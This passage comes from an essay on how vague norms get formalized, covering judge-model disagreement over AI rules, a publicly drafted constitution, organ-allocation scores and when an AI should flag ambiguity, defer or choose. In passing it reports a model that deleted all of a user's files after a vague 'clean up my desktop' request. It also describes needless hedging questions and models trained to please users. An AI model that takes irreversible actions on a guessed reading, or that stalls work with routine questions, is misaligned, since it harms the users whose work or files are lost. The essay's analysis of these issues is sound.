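Giving all five models the same instruction usually reduced disagreement. The "narrow" instruction was to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, and the "broad" one was to follow the rule's purpose. A judge given the narrow instruction would keep Fuller's military truck out of the park, while one given the broad instruction might allow it as a war memorial.

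No single instruction was best for every rule. The broad instruction lowered average entropy from 0.59 to 0.40 for a rule against making assumptions about the user, but raised it from 0.64 to 0.66 for a rule about preferring human control. An instruction to treat anything a rule doesn't list as deliberately left out lowered average entropy for the second rule from 0.64 to 0.43.

Leaving the instruction out isn't neutral either, because all five models leaned towards broad readings by default. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether to follow a law's text or its purpose, so a developer who picks the instruction that produces the most agreement also takes a side in that argument.

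### Rewriting rules until the judges agree

He and colleagues also trained a small model to rewrite five rules. The model earned a reward when a judge model reached the same verdict under the 12 reading instructions, and a smaller reward for changing few characters. The table gives shortened versions of three of the rules.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone torture, slavery or cruelty | 0.265 → 0.027 |
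| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe anyone's privacy, property or other rights | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 → 0.016 |

The first rewrite removes a duty to speak up. A pasta recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it clearly complies with the new rule. An essay that describes the slave trade without condemning it also complies, though the old rule arguably forbade such an essay. Most of the seven reviewers thought this rewrite kept the original meaning, but at least one disagreed.

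The third rewrite looks no clearer than the original, yet it removed nearly all the disagreement. Entropy measures only whether the judges agree, and they may agree because almost every response passes or almost every response fails. A rule that each response must contain at least one word would have an entropy of zero. Counting changed characters is also a weak safeguard against changes in meaning, since turning "must" into "must not" adds only four characters, including the space.

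A cruder method used prompting instead of training, and one of its rewrites replaced the rule on long-term risks with a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety. The study acknowledges that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the journal feature that published the study, lists as an open question how to refine rules without settling for mere consistency.

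### Testing a whole specification

A response that complies with one principle may break another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts by generating over 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. Doing exactly what the user wants conflicts with giving sound business advice.

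Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each of the two values, another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement score was the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value, across the twelve models' answers. If six models' answers scored 5 on a value and the other six scored 2, the standard deviation for that value would be 1.5, the researchers' threshold for high disagreement.

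Zhang and colleagues then had three judge models check five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. In scenarios where the five models disagreed most, the judges' majority vote failed all five 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. If the specification were clear, one would expect the opposite, because five different answers are more likely to include an acceptable one than five similar answers. They conclude that the specification is often at fault. In some cases, helping the user seemed to break a safety principle, but refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions.

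That explanation is plausible, but harder requests may simply cause both more disagreement and more mistakes. The judges also counted a response as failing if they found its compliance ambiguous. The result also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the verdicts, since the figure would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7% if one judge's objection had been enough to fail a response.

The three judges often disagreed. They flagged 40% of responses on average, so two verdicts picked at random would match about 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Pairs of judges actually agreed about 72% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance this represents. Here it is (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

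People would disagree about some of these cases too. A parent asked a model for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 passed the response because it contained nothing false. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Both judges treated accuracy as a requirement, but they differed on whether an omission can make a response inaccurate.

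### Newer models and longer rulebooks

The much stronger models that have since replaced these also disagree. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detailed written definitions of harmful content, and they still disagreed 191 times on a set of real conversations. In a sample checked by hand, most of the cases were ambiguous. Each model relied on a different provision of the same document, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. That decision is like choosing a detention threshold in criminal justice, and a fuller definition of harmful content wouldn't settle it.

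Worked examples help, but the choice of examples matters. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models judge whether an automated checker could verify requirements from the EU's AI Act and from FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Adding boundary rules and worked examples to the instructions cut the share of contested cases by 31 and 20 percentage points. But replacing the eight examples with eight equally correct ones changed which cases the instructions settled and raised accuracy from 58% to 76%.

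Verdicts also depend on which model acts as judge. *BMMS* (2026) rescored the same stored responses with different judges. On 40 test prompts, GPT-4o violated a hard constraint in its own specification 14 times according to the main judge, 9 times according to a Google model and 17 times according to an OpenAI model.

Even a single judge model may change its verdict on a rule when it is shown the other rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six newer models on 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's specification. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the response called it generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when shown only the rule against regulated advice, but none when shown the full list. Depending on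 the model, showing the full list shifted verdicts significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always towards leniency.

The researchers also compared each judge's overall verdict with its rule-by-rule verdicts, counting a response as a violation if it broke any rule. The verdicts conflicted in about 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Some of that growth may occur because more rules create more chances for error. If a judge wrongly found a violation in 2% of checks, and its errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in 68% of conversations. This wouldn't explain the leniency, though, because that result comes from comparing verdicts on the same rule.

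Some leniency may be reasonable, since a response can't always be both thorough and concise, and courts also read each provision in light of the rest. Liao and colleagues object that a judge model makes these allowances without anyone noticing, and may soften a rule that the developers meant to be absolute. They trained one model to match its overall verdicts to its rule-by-rule ones, which cut the share of conversations with conflicts from 71% to 38%. They accept that training it in the opposite direction, which would give a consistent but more lenient judge, would be equally valid.

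### A constitution written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, invited 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates and any that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant.

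He and colleagues list some of the opposed proposals. One participant wrote that AI should be "accepting of all races, ages, religions, sexual orientations". Another wrote that it "should not be trained with the principles of DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, and someone who thinks equality means ignoring race could vote for both. But someone who thinks it means making up for past disadvantage would see the second as a rejection of the first. Both voters could support the first statement and never discover that they read it differently.

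To choose among the statements, software sorted the participants into two groups based on how they voted. For each statement, it estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares to get a score. The statements in the final constitution scored at least 0.723. The percentages below are invented.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
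| Popular with both groups | 90% | 85% | 0.77 | Yes |
| Nearly unanimous in A | 98% | 70% | 0.69 | No |
| Divisive | 85% | 25% | 0.21 | No |
| Opposite of the divisive statement | 10% | 70% | 0.07 | No |

Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a small one, since no statement can pass without at least 72.3% support in each group. The organisers set the cut-off by taking statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, not by deciding how much agreement is enough. They then merged similar statements, and the version that Anthropic (2023) published has 75 principles.

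When a question divides the groups, this filter tends to discard both answers. The constitution then leaves the question open, and the model's behaviour depends on the remaining principles and its earlier training. Huang and colleagues also left it to the model to resolve conflicts between the surviving principles.

The filter probably also favours general statements, because each group can read them in its own way. "AI should be respectful" will attract more votes than a rule about whether to correct a user's grammar. The organisers found a high level of consensus, but only on wording. They acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to implement it, and suggest showing future participants examples of what a model would do. *Governing AI through character* argues that the exercise "relocates disagreement", because the researchers still controlled the forum and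 the rules for combining votes.

### What disagreement between models proves

Judge models can disagree because one of them has made a mistake. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* reports that when the small model GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus, it flagged too much in 93% of cases. For example, it treated the names of fictional characters as real targets, a reading that no one would defend. Differences in training can also produce disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the requests that divided the 12 models most, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility and OpenAI's models efficiency. That may reflect how each company trained its models more than any ambiguity in a rule.

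Sometimes two methods of applying the same constitution reach different verdicts and neither is mistaken. Suppose two principles favour response A, and a third, which has the best record of predicting people's choices, favours response B. A majority vote of the principles picks A, while a method that follows the most predictive principle picks B. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) treats such a difference as a sign of how much the constitution leaves unspecified.

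Agreement between models is weak evidence that people agree. Models learn from overlapping data, so five judges might all take "fair" to mean identical treatment, giving their judgments an entropy of zero, while the public is divided. Looking for disagreement among the people a rule affects is more direct. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines consequential ambiguity as the disagreement that would arise if diverse stakeholders classified concrete actions as consistent or inconsistent with a policy. However, its method uses rater personas, so the reliability of its results depends on how closely the personas resemble real people. Model disagreement can still help decide which cases to show people. Five models can quickly read 5,000 conversations, and people could then judge the few hundred that seem most likely to divide them.

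Without that step, a rewrite can settle a dispute that nobody knew about. Suppose judge models disagree about whether advice on scholarships for Black students complies with a rule to "treat people equally". The developer changes the rule to "never treat people differently because of race", and the judges now agree that the advice breaks it. The developer has decided against people who supported the original rule because they wanted to correct past disadvantage, and those people never knew there was a dispute. Exempting pasta recipes from mentioning human rights would lower the entropy in the same way, but hardly anyone would object.

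The developer has to use some wording and may have good reasons to prefer the new one. It could also keep the general rule and tell the model what to do when unsure, or train it on a record of decided cases. Knowing only that the judges' entropy has fallen isn't enough to weigh these options. Liao and colleagues had a model revise their whole list of rules to reduce ambiguity, and the two best versions added an explicit order of priority and exemptions from certain rules. An order of priority works much like the weights in the lung score, which patients, doctors and officials argued over for months. The researchers recommend that people check that the revised rules still serve their purpose. The seven reviewers in the earlier study had to say only whether a rule's meaning had changed, not whether they would have agreed to the change.

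## What the cases share and where they differ

In every case so far, people accepted a norm in general terms, and someone then had to settle a detail before a score, a program or a model could apply it.

| Case | Agreed phrase | Step that forced a choice | Rival readings | Who chose | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk scores | Scores should be fair | Choosing a metric | Equal error rates, or labels that are equally reliable for each group | The company that sold the score | Researchers proved that the metrics conflict, and philosophers still disagree about which matters |
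| Amsterdam's welfare model | Treat groups equally | Choosing a metric | Wrong flags as a share of the whole group, of those flagged, or of those with nothing to investigate | City officials | The model failed the city's own test, and the city dropped it |
| US lungs | Balance access with efficient placement | Setting weights | More priority for patients who are hard to match, or for those nearby | The transplant network's Board, against its committee's first preference | The change expires in May 2027 unless the Board acts |
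| UK livers | Help whoever benefits most | Fixing a time horizon | Years gained in the next five years, or over a lifetime | NHS Blood and Transplant | The problem became widely known after five years, and the service defended the score |
| Ventilators | Save the most lives | Fixing a time horizon | Patients who leave hospital alive, or who live for years afterwards | American states and hospitals; the German parliament | American hospitals rarely, if ever, used the rules; a court voided the German law |
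| Self-driving cars in Britain | Be as safe as a careful and competent driver | Drawing a threshold | The best 5% of drivers, or any sober, attentive driver who follows the rules | The Department for Transport, in draft | The final principles are due in 2027 |
| Speed limits | Ticket drivers who speed | Drawing a threshold and counting offences | Every reading above the limit, or each stretch of driving well above it | 52 student programmers | Their programs issued anything from no tickets to one per reading |
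| Seats in Italy's parliament | Exclude parties that already have their seats | Ordering operations | Finish one constituency at a time, or hand out whole-number seats everywhere first | Election officials, whose manual is not public | A researcher drafted an amendment that spells out the steps |
| Rules for AI models | Oppose torture and cruelty | Having to answer every case | Speak out against cruelty, or merely avoid promoting it | Researchers who reworded the rule | Judge models agreed more often, but the rule demanded less |

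### Where the disagreement surfaced

People can agree that a liver should go to the patient who would benefit most without agreeing on how many years of benefit to count, but a program can't calculate the benefit until someone enters that number.

At least in these cases, the missing details that looked least like moral choices went unexamined for longest. A weight has a name such as "placement efficiency" and a number beside it, so people can see it and object, as they did to the lung score. But a time horizon or an order of steps looks technical. The liver score's horizon drew little attention for years, and a flaw in Italian electoral law passed from one statute to the next.

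Having to answer every case is different, because people might have preferred to leave some cases unanswered. Programmers can sometimes avoid forcing an answer. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a program that ranks ethical principles and counts how many each action violates, starting with the highest priority. If two actions violate the same number at every level, the program reports that its rules don't settle the matter instead of breaking the tie arbitrarily. But it detects only ties within its own ranking. The example ranking puts truthfulness above privacy, so the program would choose revealing a friend's secret over telling a lie and wouldn't flag the case as unsettled, even though many people would rather lie.

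No parliament settled the reading in any of the cases except German triage. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* argues that system designers effectively become policy-makers, because they decide how to balance one value against another. Amsterdam's officials knew they were doing this when they chose a fairness measure, but a programmer who works through Italy's constituencies from first to last probably doesn't realize it.

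The table can't show how often formalization leads to a dispute, because it includes only cases in which someone noticed a problem. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy, gives examples where automation goes more smoothly: a bank and its customers both want to stop fraud, and a doctor and patient both want an accurate diagnosis. There may also be formulas whose time horizons nobody has questioned yet.

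### Whether formalization reveals disagreement or creates it

These cases seem to reveal what people already thought. Jana Schaich Borg, a social scientist at Duke University, took this view of an algorithm that ranks kidney patients using the answers of nearly 300 survey respondents. In The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?*, she says that AI helps unearth people's biases and bring them "out onto the table".

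The same project shows how a formula can also hide disagreement. An earlier group of respondents had disagreed about whether it was acceptable to consider a patient's dependents, so the researchers left dependents out. The algorithm therefore gave them no weight, which is what one side wanted. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) presents the project as a proof of concept and advises against using its weights in a real kidney exchange.

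The rival view is that formalization creates some of the disagreement, because people often have no answer until someone asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction and don't merely reveal them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the ratings that developers use to train AI models. It distinguishes genuine preferences from "constructed" ones, which people put together on the spot, and from "non-attitudes", which are answers people give without having an opinion.

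In one example, a person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. When people rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests with the same meaning, their scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. If people answer questions about organs as inconsistently, a committee that asks for weights may start a dispute among people who had no view on the matter.

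### What happens when researchers repeat the question

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs kept reappearing in a different layout. In the larger of two studies, the researchers analysed responses from 52 people, who saw each repeated pair up to 20 times.

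When one patient had a much stronger claim, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three harder pairs they did so 86% to 88% of the time, and 47 of the 52 people changed an answer at least once. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, since people spent longer on answers that differed from their usual ones. They wavered most when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

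In one of the hard pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. The answers split 53% to 47%, mostly because people leaned in different directions rather than because they changed their minds. Participants gave their usual answer 86% of the time, whereas someone answering at random 20 times would give their more common answer only about 59% of the time on average. At the participants' rate, two answers from the same person would match at least 76% of the time (0.864² + 0.136²), while answers from two different people would match about half the time.

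That counts against the strongest form of the rival view, but it doesn't show that the leanings existed before the study. Someone could have made up an answer in the first session and repeated it for two weeks. Participants also had to choose one patient, even if they thought either choice would be fine.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each person's answers in each session. Models of the same person on different days gave the same answer for about 80% of possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. Each same-person model was trained on one session, while the models used to compare different people were each trained on all of a participant's sessions, so random error probably lowered the 80% figure more. When the researchers simulated people who followed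 one rule perfectly, the models from different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the apparent inconsistency in people's answers could therefore come from the method.

Several of the same researchers ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some people relied on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or perhaps because they got tired and took a shortcut. Their choices would look the same either way, and the researchers conclude that data on choices can't show why people changed.

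Interviews can reveal more about the reasons. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 Americans to explain their decisions aloud. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six lacked confidence in their judgments. One participant first dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then started using them as a sign of a patient's quality of life.

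Participants also had different reasons for counting the same feature. Some treated years on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of suffering, and some as a matter of fairness to those who had waited longest. Four counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. That threshold probably came partly from the interviewers, who had told everyone beforehand that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average.

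Many participants said they weighed one feature against another, but they could say only which mattered more, not by how much. A formula like the lung score needs exact weights. Formalization therefore probably reveals which way people lean but creates much of their disagreement about precise numbers. The evidence comes from Americans with nothing at stake, though, and doctors or patients may have firmer views.

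Repeating questions and keeping only the stable answers might remove the created part, and *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes repeated sampling for roughly this reason. But the choice of how consistent a person must be to count can also change the group's verdict, because people who change their answers may differ from others in what they think. In the harmfulness ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, less consistent people were more permissive, and leaving them out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

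### A test that could separate the two views

Suppose researchers had asked the flatmates Ana, Ben and Chloe in September, before their first heating bill, how to split several imaginary bills. They could have questioned each flatmate separately, allowed "I don't mind" as an answer, and asked again two weeks later in different words. If Ben said both times that heavier users should pay more, and defended payment by use when the real bill came, the disagreement existed before anyone needed a formula. If he didn't mind in September but insisted on payment by use once he saw that it would save him £25, the bill caused the disagreement.

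The September questions might lead the flatmates to form opinions, so researchers would need a comparison group of households they didn't interview in September. If the interviewed households quarrelled more than the others in January, the questions probably caused some of the quarrelling.

They would also have to ask people what they meant. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and someone who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both pass every test of consistency. Only their explanations would show that they are judging different things.

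None of the cases includes a full test of this kind. Bigman and Gray's experiment on self-driving cars comes closest, because they varied whether people could refuse to choose. When people had to choose, their answers suggested a preference for saving women, but that preference came largely from how the question was asked. The philosophers who disagree about risk scores have firmer views, but they have thought about the subject for years, so they are a poor guide to what the public believed in 2016.

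### Whether to make norms explicit

If making a norm precise can start a quarrel, leaving it vague may sometimes be wiser. *Tragic Choices* (1978), by Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, is the classic study of this problem in how societies allocate resources that people need to survive. A society may hold both that life is beyond price and that everyone counts equally, but it can't honour both when there aren't enough kidneys. Calabresi and Bobbitt argued that societies therefore favour methods that obscure the choice, such as juries, which decide without giving reasons. When people notice which value a method sacrifices, the society moves to another.

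Sunstein's account of incompletely theorized agreements is more positive, since it presents silence about theory as a way for people to cooperate and respect each other. Coyle applies similar reasoning to algorithms, and says that compromises work by "politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". During the pandemic, a government could set the rules for an emergency loan scheme without deciding whether it was mainly meant to save jobs or to lend to firms that would repay. To automate the decisions, the government would have to choose one aim or give each a weight.

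Sunstein has also argued for explicitness. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), which he wrote with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, points out that a manager who rejects a job applicant may hide the real reason or not know it. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the data and the goal its designers chose, then rerun it on an altered application. This requires access, so the article calls for rules that make companies keep the necessary records. *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* (Coyle and Weller, 2020) makes a related argument about government. Someone has to specify what a machine-learning system should optimize, so explaining the system forces policymakers to be more open about their values and exposes trade-offs that used to be hidden.

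The Amsterdam case supports the argument about discrimination, because the city discovered its caseworkers' bias when it applied the model's bias check to them. ProPublica likewise needed recorded scores to calculate error rates for thousands of defendants.

But investigators must still decide what counts as discrimination. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies estimate the effect of race on decisions. It proposes measuring unjustified disparities instead, such as when equally qualified members of one group are less likely to be hired. Suppose an employer never sees applicants' race but prefers graduates of certain mostly white schools, who do the job no better than others. The employer would pass a test for direct effects of race but fail the one the paper proposes. With good records, investigators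 could run both tests, but they would still have to decide which one to rely on, as both sides found with COMPAS.

Coyle and Weller are right that a system's designers have to specify an objective, but the public may not find out what it is. In 2020, for example, the pandemic forced British schools to cancel exams, so the government used an algorithm to set grades. According to Coyle, it relied mostly on each school's grades from earlier years. An outstanding pupil at a school with poor results therefore had little chance of a top grade, while private schools with small classes largely escaped the adjustment. After a few days of uproar, the government gave pupils the grades their teachers had predicted.

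Coyle attributes this failure to poorly defined goals. But officials had a goal, to prevent grade inflation, and hadn't announced it. Coyle acknowledges that statisticians might have warned them if they had announced it. The case is therefore better evidence for publishing objectives than for leaving them vague.

Ventilator triage supports both sides. As Calabresi and Bobbitt would have expected, the rationing scores upset people, and since hospitals hardly used them, the states caused that distress for little direct benefit. But disability groups could challenge the rules in Alabama and Utah only because the states had written them down. They would have found it much harder to challenge a doctor who privately thought disabled patients should come last.

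The speed limit and the lung list show whom vagueness tends to harm. Lenient policing suits most drivers, but not the driver an officer singles out. When local organisations skip down the lung list, the patients they pass over may never learn that it happened. Hidden discretion prevents conflict partly because the people it harms are unaware of the harm.

Sunstein's two positions can be reconciled. People can accept a published weight, such as the lung score's original 10 points for efficiency, for different reasons. Making a norm explicit mainly threatens agreements in which the parties accept the same words but expect different results, as the activists and drivers do when they both accept a limit of 55 mph.

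Some of those agreements are temporarily useful. A government facing a wave of bankruptcies could reasonably start lending before it settled what the loans were for, then correct its mistakes in a later round. That justification is weaker for a lung transplant score, because a patient who loses a place on the list may die before the correction.

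## Whether an AI should flag the ambiguity, defer or choose

People now often ask an AI model to write the formula, so the model may be the first to come across the ambiguity. Suppose Ben asks a model for a spreadsheet that splits the flat's £300 heating bill fairly. The model could tell Ben that "fairly" has several readings, leave the decision to all three flatmates, or pick a reading and fill in the cells. The best response depends mainly on how serious a mistake would be and whether Ben is the right person to ask.

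### Flagging the ambiguity

People can only object to a choice they know about. If the spreadsheet splits the bill by use without comment, Ana sees that she owes £150 and may assume the figure is simple arithmetic. A note explaining that she would owe £100 under equal shares and £60 by income would let her dispute the choice of method.

The best objection to flagging ambiguity is that almost every request is ambiguous in some way. Someone who asks for a good restaurant, for example, hasn't said whether price matters. If a model flagged every ambiguity, people would learn to skip its questions, as they skip cookie notices, and would miss the ones that mattered. A warning on every answer would also protect the developer from complaints without helping anyone decide.

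A flag is more useful if it describes the result of each reading. Ben can understand the choice if he sees the three amounts Ana might owe, whereas being told that "fairness is subjective" doesn't help him. Even a specific flag can mislead, because whoever lists the readings also decides what people will discuss. For instance, a list of fairness measures leaves out the option of not scoring people at all, which Amsterdam's Participation Council preferred.

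### Whether an answer can be correct, unbiased and decisive

Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, argues that flagging has a cost that no model can avoid. When the information in a request allows more than one answer, a model cannot always be correct, unbiased and useful at once. The definitions are strict. A correct answer must follow from the information given, an unbiased one must not favour an option without support in that information, and a useful one must name a concrete choice. (CAP is a theorem about databases spread over several computers. When the connection between the computers fails, the database must either refuse some requests or risk giving inconsistent answers.)

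In Venugopal's main example, a user asks which of two students should get a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, and student B has an average of 8.7 and severe need. A rule based on merit picks A and a rule based on need picks B. A weighted rule could pick either, depending on the weights and on how the designer scores grades and need. If the designer divides grades by 10 and counts severe need as 1 and moderate need as 0.5, A wins only if grades get more than 86% of the weight. If the designer instead, on each measure, gives 1 to the student with the higher grades or greater need and 0 to the other, A wins if grades get more than 50%.

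Venugopal presents the trilemma as a conjecture, but it follows almost directly from the definitions and is simpler than a trilemma. If the information doesn't settle who should get the scholarship, naming either student counts as incorrect, whether or not the model is also biased. Being decisive therefore conflicts with being correct and with being unbiased. Those two never conflict with each other, since a model can satisfy both by asking which criterion applies.

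The practical advice is more valuable than the theorem. A model can answer conditionally, recommending student A if the scholarship rewards merit and student B if it relieves need, or it can recommend one student and state the assumption behind the choice. Venugopal also warns against answering that both students are equally deserving, because the information doesn't support that claim either.

Under Venugopal's policy, a model should ask when the user has given no criterion, answer conditionally when several criteria are plausible, and recommend with a stated assumption when the user needs a decision. The scholarship request could easily meet all three conditions, and the policy doesn't specify which response to use in that case.

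### When a question is worth its cost

A simple comparison can help. Let p be the chance that the model acts on the wrong reading if it doesn't ask, and q the chance that it still does so after asking. L is the loss from a wrong reading, and c is the cost of asking, including the delay. Asking pays when

pL > c + qL

or, equivalently, when (p − q)L > c. The figures below are only an illustration.

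| Situation | p | q | L | c | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user knows the answer | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| The stakes are low | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| The user has stopped reading questions carefully | 0.3 | 0.25 | 100 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| The public disagrees, and the model asks the user | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 | 5 | 30 | 35 |
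| The public disagrees, and the user consults the people affected | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 15 | 30 | 25 |

The first row fits an example from OpenAI (2025), in which a user tells a model to "clean up my desktop" and the model deletes all the files. The user knows whether they wanted the files deleted or tidied into folders, so one question removes most of the risk. The third row shows why routine hedging is harmful. Each needless question makes the next one less effective, until asking gains nothing even when the stakes are high.

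In the fourth row, a city official might ask a model to write a screening rule for benefit claims that treats groups equally. The official can tell the model which reading they prefer, but a user can't settle the question for third parties. The answer doesn't make that reading any more acceptable to the people who will be screened, so q stays at 0.3 and asking subtracts 5 with no benefit. Ben's answer could even be worse than a guess, because he stands to gain £25 from payment by use.

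The model may still have a good reason to ask the official, who might know that the elected council has already decided the matter. It could also suggest consulting the people affected, which in the last row is still worthwhile even though it costs three times as much as asking the user.

The comparison ignores the fact that the official spends the time while the applicants suffer the loss. A model trained to please its users will probably set L too low when the loss falls on somebody else. The comparison also assumes that one reading is right. In a dispute with no right answer, p could instead stand for the chance that the body responsible for the rule would later reject the model's reading. That is easier to estimate, but it assumes that such a body exists.

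### Leaving the decision to someone else

If a model defers, the decision stays with people who can be held accountable for it. Council members who adopt an unpopular fairness measure can lose the next election, while a model faces no such consequence and its developer may never hear about the case.

But the model must first find someone with standing to decide, and who has that standing may be part of the dispute. In the argument over lungs, the transplant network's committee had the medical expertise, its Board had the vote, and the federal agency had the legal duty of oversight. Germany's constitutional court told "the legislature" to write a triage law, then found that the federal parliament had no power to write it. The person using the model often has the power to impose a reading but no standing to do so. For example, a landlord who asks for a fair way to divide repair costs among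 tenants can put any formula in the lease.

Delay also benefits some people. In the disputed Tuscan count, the candidate whom officials had declared elected had no reason to hurry the investigation. While the American kidney project was paused, patients who do well under the older classes kept their advantage. Deferring to a committee therefore has the same effect as choosing the existing rule until the committee meets.

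Deferring may be acceptable if the wait is short and the existing rule is tolerable. A model can make the delay more acceptable by pointing out who gains from it and suggesting a date for the decision. Deferring can't help in a crash, when a car has no time to consult anyone.

An AI can sometimes defer without waiting for a decision, because the responsible body may have already made one. A programmer who automates Italy's seat count can follow the procedure officials already use, whichever reading of the clause the programmer prefers. While Germany's triage law was in force, anyone designing hospital software would have had to leave age out, even if convinced that including it would save more people.

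### Choosing one reading for everyone

For most gaps in a norm, choosing a reading is sensible because it lets the AI finish the task. Hardly anyone would want a program to stop and ask whether one long stretch of speeding is one offence or 500. When the norm's accepted purpose clearly favours one reading, a model that chooses it is doing what a competent clerk would do.

Choosing a reading is a problem when reasonable people would choose differently, because a widely used model repeats its choice everywhere. Suppose ten employers are looking for a "good applicant", and each has a 30% chance of reading the phrase in a way that favours a particular candidate. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten turn her down is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If they all use one model's reading, which has the same 30% chance of favouring her, the chance is 70%. This can happen even if nobody at the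 company that built the model intended it or thought about candidates like her.

But if ten employers read a norm in ten different ways, two equally qualified people can get different results just because of where they applied. A single reading is also easier to examine and correct than ten private ones, as Sunstein and his co-authors argued about hiring algorithms. That advantage depends on someone outside the company knowing what the reading is, so it is lost when a developer lets a model choose silently, even though the same reading is applied to everyone.

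An AI that chooses between readings of a norm may not choose the same one for everyone. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found that details such as a vivid description of suffering typically shifted models' moral choices by 5 to 15 percentage points. The same model may therefore read a norm differently for two people who describe their cases differently.

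### Five ways to choose between readings

Philosophers have worked out several methods for acting under moral uncertainty, when someone doesn't know which moral theory is right. A model or a committee can use the same methods when it is unclear which reading of a norm is right.

Suppose a school can pay for one programme and wants it to help the pupils who need it most. "Need" might mean low marks, low family income or having no adult at home in the afternoon. The head teacher's credences in these readings, meaning how likely she thinks each is to be correct, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The school could offer tutoring (option X) or an afternoon club with a meal and help with homework (option Y). The options score as follows out of 10.

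| Reading of "need" | Credence | X: tutoring | Y: afternoon club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low marks | 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
| Low income | 0.3 | 0 | 8 |
| No adult at home | 0.2 | 0 | 8 |

The simplest method is to act on the theory you think most likely to be true, which philosophers call following your favourite theory. The head teacher's favourite reading is low marks, so she picks tutoring. This takes little calculation, but it ignores the other two readings, which hold half of her credence, and gives up a great deal on them to gain one point on her favourite.

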